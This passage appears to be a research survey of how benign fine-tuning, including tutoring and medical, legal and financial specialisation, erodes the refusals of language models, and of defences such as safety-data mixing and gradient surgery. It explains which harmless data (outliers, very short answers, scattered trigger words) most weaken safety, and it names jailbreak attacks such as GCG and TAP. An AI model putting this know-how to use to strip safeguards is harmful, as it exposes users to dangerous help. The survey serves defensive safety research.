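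One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 1.02 at the end of the template in the original Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Alpaca, the score fell to 0.52 and the model complied. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

Fine-tuning inevitably changes the model's activations at the end of the template, because the model computes the first word of its reply there and is being trained on new replies. To account for this, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether a request was long or short. At the end of the template, this probe's median retention was 0.72 where refusals had survived and 0.58 where they had weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs this position in general, but the loss of harmfulness information follows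 the loss of refusals much more closely than the loss of length information does.

Yi and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2025 with a simpler measurement. They took the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused, $C_r$, and of harmless requests that it accepted, $C_a$. For the activation $h$ of a new request, they calculated

$$s(h)=\cos(h,C_r)-\cos(h,C_a)$$

A positive value means the request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused. After fine-tuning, harmful requests that the model answered still had positive values at the end of the request, but mostly negative ones at the end of the template. The pattern was the same for ordinary data and for data with 10% harmful examples. Fine-tuning had mainly weakened the refusal signal and left the model's recognition of harm largely intact. Yi and colleagues used this recognition of harm to build a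 defence for AI tutors.

Probes can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has forgotten which requests are harmful.

How quickly safety recovers is also some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't make the model forget its safety training. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The evidence is limited because a few refusals could also teach the model a crude new habit of refusing, rather than restore an old skill.

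Guo and colleagues also made a fine-tuned model begin its reply with an apology. In a version that had received extra safety training before the Alpaca examples, this cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. They take this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge had survived, but it is weak evidence because even base models tend to continue a refusal that has begun.

Models do forget when training is heavy enough. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even 100 examples lowered it to 55.0%. A model damaged this badly has lost general knowledge as well as its refusals, and its owner would probably notice.

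### How can unrelated training reach the refusals?

If the model still recognises harm, something must have disturbed the step from recognition to refusal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of how training on an unrelated task could do this, and give mathematics tutoring as their example. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the damage to a skill such as refusal is approximately

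$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's replies are to changes to the weights in each direction. Safety seems to be very sensitive to changes in only a few directions. A random change to billions of weights would lie almost entirely outside those directions, so fine-tuning on an unrelated task ought to be safe.

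Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is not random in this way. Its first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path of training towards them. If $\gamma$ is the strength of this effect and $t$ is training time, the distance moved in sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$. Damage depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to

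$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

The theorem applies only to early training, and its simplest version assumes that the original model is already perfectly aligned. Developers also can't use it to identify which datasets have a large $\gamma$. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, the attack success rate rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of training. That looks more like early damage than damage that starts slowly and accelerates, although the theorem concerns the probabilities of good replies, not the attack success rate.

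Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 Alpaca examples, refusals were 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the final layer as before. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the sensitivity of correct answers rose to only 1.2 times its earlier level. In the Alpaca-trained model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger.

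Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model turns that activation directly into probabilities for the next word, so replacing it would transfer almost any difference between the two models, wherever the difference arose.

The early layers can matter as well. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the ten examples that teach an obedient identity. The jailbreak rate was 99.80% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 1.15% when the researchers froze the lowest six layers during training. The fault may therefore appear near the output even if it didn't start there.

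### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

A second explanation is that particular examples in the harmless data weaken safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) introduced a way to find them by selecting the harmless examples most similar to a set of harmful ones and least similar to a set of safe ones. The method compares examples using either the model's activations or the gradients, which are the changes each example would make to the weights.

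In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers instead, which requires no harmful examples for comparison. They scored each example by how strongly a training step on it would affect the model's error on that same example. Examples with high scores are unusual for the model. They hypothesized that safety training keeps a model within a familiar range, and that outliers can push it out of that range even when their content is harmless.

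More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. Fine-tuning on answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama 2 7B Chat much more harmful. Guan and colleagues connect this to shallow alignment, since such short answers train only the opening of a reply. But the fine-tuned model also answered harmful questions in a word or two, which limits the harm it can do. They therefore adjusted the score to favour longer answers and called the new version Self-Inf-N.

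The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The numbers are average harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the test instructions written by Qi and colleagues.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples similar to harmful ones | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 outliers (Self-Inf-N) | 3.47 | 3.71 |

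For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave a score of 3.55. The outliers were about as damaging, but moderation tools flagged far fewer of them. Outliers selected with Llama 2 7B also weakened safety in models from other developers and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Mixing them into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples at a rate of 1% still made the model clearly more harmful, especially with small batches.

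This is good evidence that a few harmless examples can do a great deal of damage, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety only when the data includes especially damaging examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that should have been least damaging. This helped, but most of the damage remained. After full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 76.2% with 100 random examples, 66.7% with examples chosen by Guan and colleagues' selection method, and 52.7% with examples chosen by similarity to harmful data.

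The two studies also got different results with random examples, which had no effect on Llama 2's safety in one study but severely weakened Llama 3.1's in the other. The model and the training settings both differed, so the cause is unclear. Selecting examples carefully may matter most when the training is too mild for random ones to do much damage.

### Data that resemble the original safety data

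Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are fragile when the new task resembles the data originally used to make the model safe. They reason that safety training on a narrow range of text produces refusals that depend on that range, and that further training within it easily overwrites those refusals rather than reinforcing them.

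Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own safe models from the base versions of Llama 2. They started with about 7,700 harmful prompts and safe replies. For each new task, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 of these examples, choosing the most similar to the task, the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between activations at the end of each example. They trained a model on each selection and ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned it on the new task.

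These are the shares of unsafe replies after fine-tuning models that had received 5,000 safety examples. SAMSum is a set of messenger conversations with summaries.

| Model and new task | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% |
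| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in every row, and the largest gap was 10.33 points. But before any fine-tuning, the 13B models in that comparison with the most similar safety data already gave unsafe replies to an average of 16.67% of harmful prompts across the tasks, compared with 10.33% for the others. Part of the gap may therefore not come from fine-tuning. The 7B models were almost equally safe before fine-tuning, and their gaps were only 3 to 5 points.

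Some other results don't fit this pattern. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model trained on 1,000 random safety examples gave unsafe replies 56.33% of the time, compared with 48.33% for the one trained on the 1,000 most similar examples. The amount of safety data also made a larger difference than its similarity. The 7B model trained on all 7,700 examples gave unsafe replies 32.33% of the time after the same fine-tuning, less often than any model trained on a selected subset. Similarity to the safety data probably has an effect, but these results suggest it is small.

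Hsiung and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on examples that resemble each other can weaken safety. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by activation and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a group that asked for lists. This weakened safety more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data. The result suggests that repetitive formats carry some risk, whatever their subject.

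### Learning to answer instead of refusing

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) focus on how a training example changes the model's behaviour. If the fine-tuning data pair a helpful answer with a harmless request that the model would have refused, training shifts the model from refusing to complying. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the same shift on harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked when a shift learned on harmless requests would carry over to harmful ones.

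They took ordinary instructions with harmless answers and inserted one, two or four words that tend to trigger refusals into the instructions, leaving the answers unchanged. The words went at the start of the instruction, at the end, or scattered through it. For any given number of inserted words, all three versions contained the same words, so only their position differed.

The researchers first measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused the altered instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each version for 300 steps and tested it on 520 harmful requests that contained none of the inserted material. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of altered harmless instructions that the original model refused. The second is the attack success rate after fine-tuning, measured by phrase matching. The original model's attack success rate was 0.01.

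| Position of trigger words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at the start | 1.00 → 0.13 | 0.81 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| Block at the end | 0.72 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.06 | 0.94 → 0.05 |
| Scattered | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.32 | 0.91 → 0.69 |

The two lower cells in the last column give the clearest comparison. The same four words caused nearly the same initial refusal whether they were a block at the end (0.94) or scattered (0.91). After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.05 with the block and 0.69 with the scattered words.

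Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. When the trigger words are always at the end, the model can fit the training data by learning to ignore the last few words. That rule doesn't help with a harmful request that has no such ending, so the model still refuses it. When the words are scattered, no simple rule about position fits the data, and the model learns to refuse less in general.

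Removing the shortcut was not enough by itself. A single scattered word produced an initial refusal rate of only 0.33, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0.11. For fine-tuning on harmless data to weaken safety, therefore, the original model must refuse many of the harmless examples, and the model in training must also have no narrow rule that lets it answer them while leaving its other refusals unchanged.

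Each cell in the table comes from one training run with one random seed. Since Cao and colleagues saw differences of up to 26 points between seeds, the small differences in the table may be noise. The 64-point gap between scattered words and a block at the end is much less likely to be noise, but it still needs to be replicated. Wang and colleagues also have no independent way to measure whether a dataset offers a shortcut, so they can identify one only by building it into the data or by seeing its effects.

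A further experiment paired the same answers with four versions of 100 harmless requests, which the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After fine-tuning on each version, the average harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, on the scale from 1 to 5. This supports the first condition, although the experiment again used one seed. A larger dataset of suspicious-sounding but harmless requests raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.01 to 2.82, although Llama Guard flagged none of its examples. Openly harmful data raised the score to 4.64.

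An important test of this theory was inconclusive because the models learned to refuse most requests, harmful or not. If the shift from refusing to complying is what weakens safety, then pairing the same suspicious requests with refusals should leave safety intact. Models trained this way refused every harmful request, but they also refused 66.5% or 100% of ordinary ones, depending on how varied the training refusals were.

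The theory also doesn't fully explain the results on ordinary instruction data. A model refuses hardly any of the requests in Alpaca, so there is little refusal to unlearn. Consistent with this, a cleaned version of Alpaca did almost no damage to safety in Wang and colleagues' own tests. But Cao and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, found large safety losses after training on Alpaca with other settings. Something besides unlearning refusals must have contributed to those losses. Training on thousands of responses that open helpfully may make the model more likely to comply with any request, even if it would not have refused any of the training requests.

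### What this means for tutoring data

None of these experiments compared the explanations on real tutoring conversations, so the predictions in this table are inferences.

| Explanation | Tutoring data that should do most damage |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | A large file of lessons on any subject, with heavy training of all the weights |
| Outliers and harmful-like examples | A few unusual exchanges, such as one-word answers or long runs of lists |
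| Similarity to the safety data | Lessons that resemble the developer's safety examples, such as questions about cheating or drugs |
| Learning to answer instead of refusing | Varied harmless questions that the original model tends to refuse |

If the last of these explanations is right, training on algebra should be fairly safe, because models have no reason to refuse algebra questions. Lessons on chemical poisons, sexual health or computer security would be riskier. A student may ask a legitimate question about how a toxin affects the body, and a cautious model may refuse to answer. Training the tutor to answer many such questions, in many wordings, could weaken its refusals elsewhere. If the questions all came under the same heading, the model might instead learn an exception for that heading.

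The closest evidence is for GSM8K, a dataset of word problems that resemble school mathematics. Fine-tuning on it left refusals mostly intact in seven of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on GSM8K alone and found an attack success rate of only 0.03. The shortcut idea could explain both results, since a model can learn to solve mathematics problems in a certain style without changing how it treats other requests.

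Real tutoring data would probably be less uniform than a list of word problems and more like Alpaca, because students ask for explanations, summaries, examples and help with essays. The OLMo 2 result also shows that even narrow mathematics data can weaken safety in some models. A school could check for the risk that Wang and colleagues describe by running the original model on its lesson file before training and counting the refusals. A low count would not show that the file is safe, because Alpaca would pass the same check.

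## How much safety do models lose when specialised for medicine, law or other fields?

Training a safety-trained model on medical, legal or financial data often lowers its refusal rate for plainly worded harmful requests by only a few percentage points. Specialised models look much weaker under attack and in tests of a profession's own rules, but much of that evidence doesn't compare the same model before and after specialisation.

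### Small models before and after training

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small chat models on healthcare, legal and financial data, one field at a time. The healthcare set had 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The legal set had 15,000 examples about court rulings and contract clauses, and the financial set had 15,000 examples of financial questions and sentiment labelling. Paramkusham used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen original weights in four bits each, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

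The table gives the average results for two of the models. The attack success rate was measured by phrase matching on 200 HarmBench requests without jailbreaks. TruthfulQA uses questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods, and a higher score is better.

| Model and training data | Attack success rate | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, healthcare | 1.5% → 11.8% | 53.1% → 46.2% |
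| Gemma 2 2B, legal | 1.5% → 2.2% | 53.1% → 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, finance | 1.5% → 4.3% | 53.1% → 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 8.5% → 13.3% | 43.4% → 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | 8.5% → 10.2% | 43.4% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 8.5% → 11.2% | 43.4% → 45.6% |

Healthcare data weakened refusals most in both models, and legal data least. Gemma's refusals barely changed after legal training, falling by between one and two requests out of 200. Truthfulness followed a different pattern. Gemma lost 10% to 13% of its original score after healthcare and financial training, while Llama became slightly more truthful after legal and financial training even though it refused a little less often.

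The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests before training and almost none afterwards, so its refusal rate had no room to fall. Paramkusham also tested for social bias, but with only 100 questions the margin of error was about ten points, larger than any change in Gemma or Llama. Adding misleading statements to the training data did not consistently make refusals or truthfulness worse.

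These losses are much smaller than those Cao and colleagues found after training larger models on Alpaca's general instructions, and closer to their results for MedQA, the medical exam questions that make up most of Paramkusham's healthcare set. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that models refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA. The field alone is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose.

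Paramkusham's test may also understate the loss in a real product, because the training examples used one prompt format and the safety test used each model's own chat format. If a company kept the training format in its product, the model might refuse less often than it did in the test.

### Plain requests and attacks

A specialised model can refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request and still be easy to jailbreak. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models that other developers had specialised from Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows attack success rates. GCG adds an optimised suffix to the request, and TAP uses a second model to search for a successful prompt in ordinary language. The last column covers plainly worded harmful requests from the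 model's own field.

| Specialised model | Plain general requests | GCG | TAP | Requests from its field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% | 31% | 22% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, legal | 0% | 66% | 58% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, financial | 0% | 62% | 28% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% | 36% | 36% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, financial | 21% | 66% | 8% | 71.8% |

All three Llama models look perfectly safe when tested only on plain general requests. However, these figures don't show how much resistance the models lost through specialisation, because Chhabra and colleagues compared them with versions repaired by their own method, SPECTRA, and did not report the original models' results under the same attacks. The models may have had some of the weakness before they were specialised.

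The columns are also not strictly comparable. In the last row, TAP appears to do worse than no attack, possibly because GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the TAP results and a HarmBench classifier judged the results for plain requests.

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested how well seven open models resisted attacks before and after fine-tuning for cybersecurity. The training data was unusually risky, consisting of 54,928 instructions and responses about malware, phishing and similar subjects. They attacked each model with automatically generated prompts and scored its resistance from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and the other six models all ended at 0.40 or below. Llama's accuracy on 10,000 cybersecurity questions rose from 71.3% to 88.5%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have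 missed the loss of resistance.

The training data deliberately included malicious content, such as phishing material and harmful code, which makes the experiment closer to harmful than to benign fine-tuning. ElZemity and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the harmless examples alone, so their results can't show how much safety a model would lose from ordinary cybersecurity training.

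### How far the scores can shift

Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate was 10.2% after legal training, though the first version of Paramkusham's paper reported about 70% because of a scoring error. The scoring program looked for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote them with a curly one, so the program counted many refusals as successful attacks. Paramkusham got the lower figure by correcting the program and rescoring the same replies.

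Comparing the specialised model with its original version did not cancel out this error, because training had changed how the model wrote its refusals. The faulty program therefore overstated the specialised model's rate by far more than the original's, which it put at 13.0% instead of 8.5%.

Scores vary even when the scoring program works properly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 general instructions from either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each combination with five random seeds and tested the model on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench after each of five passes through the data. Fine-tuning weakened safety in every combination, but the size of the loss varied from run to run. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests with one seed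 and 82% with another.

Even a single fine-tuned model got different scores when the researchers repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to the model's choice of words. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than those of the original models. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate of harmful compliance, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

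Paramkusham's attack success rates for the same model and data differed by up to eight percentage points between seeds. Most of the safety losses in medicine, law and finance were small, and only Gemma's loss after healthcare training was larger than that difference. The consistent increase in attack success is more convincing than any single figure, because the rate rose in all six rows of the first table.

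A change in the attack success rate also doesn't measure how harmful the new answers are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of replies to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's replies became more toxic on average. Llama complied more often too, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. At least one of the Llama replies counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

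### General safety and a profession's own rules

Most of the tests above cover general harms such as violence, fraud and malware. Professions have further rules, which a model can break even if it does well on the general tests. Chhabra and colleagues' medical version of Llama 2 answered none of the plain harmful requests on general topics but 28.8% of the harmful medical ones.

Those medical requests come from *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a medically safe model as one whose output is accurate and consistent with the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics, which cover duties such as honesty, confidentiality and responsibility to the patient. A typical request that violates these principles is for help altering a patient's record to hide a mistaken diagnosis.

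The benchmark contains 1,800 such requests, half for testing models and half for training them. GPT-4 wrote 900, and Llama 2 wrote the other 900 after a jailbreak overcame its refusal. Twenty-five doctors each reviewed a sample of 25 and confirmed that the requests broke the principles. To score a model, GPT-3.5 rates each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

The average scores of six medical models ranged from 1.90 to 2.98 on the requests written by GPT-4, and from 1.36 to 2.11 on those written by Llama 2. GPT-4's requests used more medical jargon, which may have made the harm harder for the models to recognise. These scores don't measure a loss of safety, because the developers built the models on versions without safety training.

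Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its responses violated medical principles. Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

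Results varied widely around this average, depending on the developer. The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its general counterpart at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion. Many of the medical models were based on Llama, whose models had an average violation rate of 80.7% in this study, so specialisation had limited room to make them worse.

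MedSafetyBench mostly tests requests from someone who wants a doctor or assistant to behave unethically. A patient with an honest question faces other dangers, such as a confident wrong diagnosis. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatientSafetyBench to cover these dangers, with 466 patient questions. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lists the benchmark's five categories as dangerous advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice, health misinformation, and discrimination. *CARES* adds attacks to medical testing, with more than 18,000 prompts that include direct, indirect, obfuscated and role-play versions at four levels of harm.

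Law and finance have no equally established test. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides 887 legal and 911 financial requests that violate the professional codes of the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, along with 837 medical ones. Each request was kept only if three experts in the field agreed that it was a violation. Several specialised models did badly. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's problem and suggested a workaround. But the study compared different models, so it can't show whether specialisation caused the failures.

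In 2026, Chhabra and colleagues still described standardised safety benchmarks for law and finance as limited, and wrote their own sets of 201 legal and 142 financial prompts. In cybersecurity, ElZemity and colleagues based their tests on a list of ten common weaknesses in applications that use language models. The list covers how attackers exploit these applications more than which requests a security assistant should refuse. Tutoring needs different tests, because a tutor can do harm by giving a correct answer.

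### A comparison worth running

Anyone specialising a model should test it against the exact version they started from. They should use the same judge and temperature for both, along with the prompt format and system prompt that the product will use. The harmful requests should include general ones, the same requests under attack, and some that break the field's own rules. Testers should run attacks that optimise prompts separately on each version, since a suffix found for the original may fail on the specialised model for reasons unrelated to safety.

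The comparison also needs to include harmless requests from the field and a test of the specialised task. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, adding a safety reminder to MedGemma 4B's prompts raised its refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

A company that plans to release one trained model can test that model several times without training others from different random seeds. But it needs to train with several seeds to decide whether one dataset or training method is safer than another.

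Because both versions receive the same $n$ requests, the useful information is in the requests where the outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number that only the specialised model answers and $c$ the number that only the original answers. The change in attack success rate and its standard error are

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a clinic tests a model and its specialised version on the same 400 harmful requests. The original answers 12. The specialised version answers 40, including 32 that the original refused, and refuses 4 that the original answered. The attack success rate has risen by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10 points. Someone should then read the 32 new answers, which could be real harmful help, nonsense, or refusals that the judge failed to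 recognise.

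## How can safety be trained together with the specialised task?

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model only for its performance on the new task, so nothing in the training protects its refusals. Several methods add that protection during training. Some include safety data or limit how far the model can move from its original state. Others change how much the model learns from each example, or attach a temporary module that the developer removes afterwards.

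Papers on these methods usually report a harmful score, the share of replies to harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. This is equivalent to an attack success rate. Most of the tests use harmful requests with no jailbreak added.

### Why screening the data is not enough

Removing harmful examples before training is an obvious precaution, but filters miss some. The moderation model that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used in *Lisa* misses 7.71% of harmful examples. In a file of 5,000 examples, it would miss about 39 if 10% were harmful and about 308 if 80% were. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with only ten harmful examples.

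In the tests by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, filtering cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 35.0% when 10% of the data were harmful. When 80% were harmful, filtering cut it only from 45.4% to 43.2%. Adding their own training method to the filter lowered the rate in the 80% case to 35.5%.

*Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a cruder filter that dropped the examples the model predicted least well. After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, with no defence, Llama 3 8B replied safely to 15.2% of harmful requests. Filtering out half of the dataset raised this to 51.2%, while keeping all of it and adding ordinary safety data raised it to 82.7%.

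Even a perfect filter would not solve the problem of benign fine-tuning, because benign data contains nothing for it to remove. A strict filter might also delete material that a tutor needs, such as a chemistry lesson on poisons.

### The joint objective

Most of the alternatives are versions of one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_0)$$

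The task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is low when the model gives the answers in the specialised data, and the safety loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when it gives the safe replies in the safety data. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from $\theta_0$, the original safety-trained model. It can compare either the two models' weights or their next-token probabilities.

The weight $\rho$ sets how much safety counts relative to the task. At zero, the safety data have no effect. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 while training Gemma 3 4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. As $\rho$ rose, the attack success rate fell from 4.40% to 3.40%, and task accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%. Above 10, accuracy kept falling with almost no further gain in safety. A very large $\rho$ can also make a model refuse too much if the safety data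 contain only refusals.

The weight $\lambda$ limits drift in every direction, including those that help with the task. An infinite $\lambda$ would keep the model exactly as safe as the original but prevent it from learning anything. When Huang and colleagues raised the weight on a similar penalty from 0 to 10, the attack success rate fell from 49.0% to 36.3% and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. They also tried the penalty without any safety data. Averaged over five shares of harmful data, this gave a lower attack success rate than their full method (32.5% compared with 39.6%), but also lower accuracy (87.0% compared with 94.8%).

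### When the two gradients conflict

A gradient gives the rate at which a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The task loss and the safety loss each have their own gradient. As an illustration, take an invented model with only two weights, a task gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a safety gradient of $(1,3)$. Their dot product is

$$2\times 1+(-1)\times 3=-1$$

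Because this is negative, a step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by $(-0.02,\,0.01)$, the task loss falls by about 0.05, and the safety loss rises by about 0.01.

Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}=(2,-1)+0.1\,(1,3)=(2.1,-0.7)$$

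The dot product of $(2.1,-0.7)$ and $(1,3)$ is zero, so a step along the corrected gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order (ignoring the curvature of the loss). The task loss still falls by about 0.049.

Adding the two gradients, with weight $\rho$ on the safety gradient, would also protect safety here as long as $\rho$ was above 0.1. But a model that is already safe has a low safety loss and usually a short safety gradient. If the safety gradient were $(0.1,0.3)$, $\rho$ would have to be above 1. The corrected task gradient would still be $(2.1,-0.7)$, because the correction depends only on the direction of the safety gradient. Surgery should therefore help most when the ordinary safety loss has a short gradient.

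SafeGrad makes this correction whenever the gradients conflict, then adds the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data, so on average there was no conflict to remove. The similarity was $-0.05$ when a quarter of the data were harmful and $-0.16$ when all of them were, compared with about $-0.14$ in the invented example.

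*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the safety and task gradients conflict in a large fraction of training steps. Its method picks one of the two at random and corrects it, so that neither objective always takes priority. Correcting the safety gradient in the example gives $(1.4,2.8)$, which instead leaves the task loss unchanged.

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma on 1,000 examples and raised the harmful share from 5% to 25%. The attack success rate rose from 34.9% to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% with SafeGrad, and accuracy was only 0.6 points lower on average. They did not include a wholly harmless dataset in this comparison. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later tested one, using Llama 3 8B and mathematics problems. SafeGrad reached 13.1%, little better than the 15.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, as the absence of conflict would suggest.

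### Changing the data

The simplest way to train safety and the specialised task together is to mix safety examples into the task data. This is called replay when the safety examples come from earlier training. If a shuffled file contains $n$ task examples and $m$ safety examples, training on it is equivalent to using the joint objective with $\rho=m/n$ and no drift penalty.

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, compared mixing with other methods on Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 examples, combining school mathematics problems from GSM8K with a varying share of harmful data. Lisa alternates between safety and task training. Their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, uses a temporary harmful module. The table gives the attack success rates.

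| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixing | Lisa | Buffer-and-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 75.2% | 19.6% | 29.9% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 8.8% |

On harmless data, mixing worked as well as the most elaborate method and left task accuracy almost unchanged (70.4% compared with 70.6%). The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it is unclear how much of the 33.0% came from fine-tuning.

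Mixing safety examples into the training data fails when harmful examples outnumber them. In the SafeGrad experiments, which used 100 safety examples, the attack success rate with mixing was 3.1% with 50 harmful examples and 37.5% with 250. A company that knows its data are harmless can choose a suitable number of safety examples in advance, but a fine-tuning service can't, because it doesn't know how many harmful examples a customer has uploaded.

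The original model can also regenerate the safe replies so that they match its own style. SafeGrad uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token as the training target, which gives much more information per example than one written refusal. With only ten safety prompts, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time when training used these probabilities and 31.5% of the time when it used written refusals.

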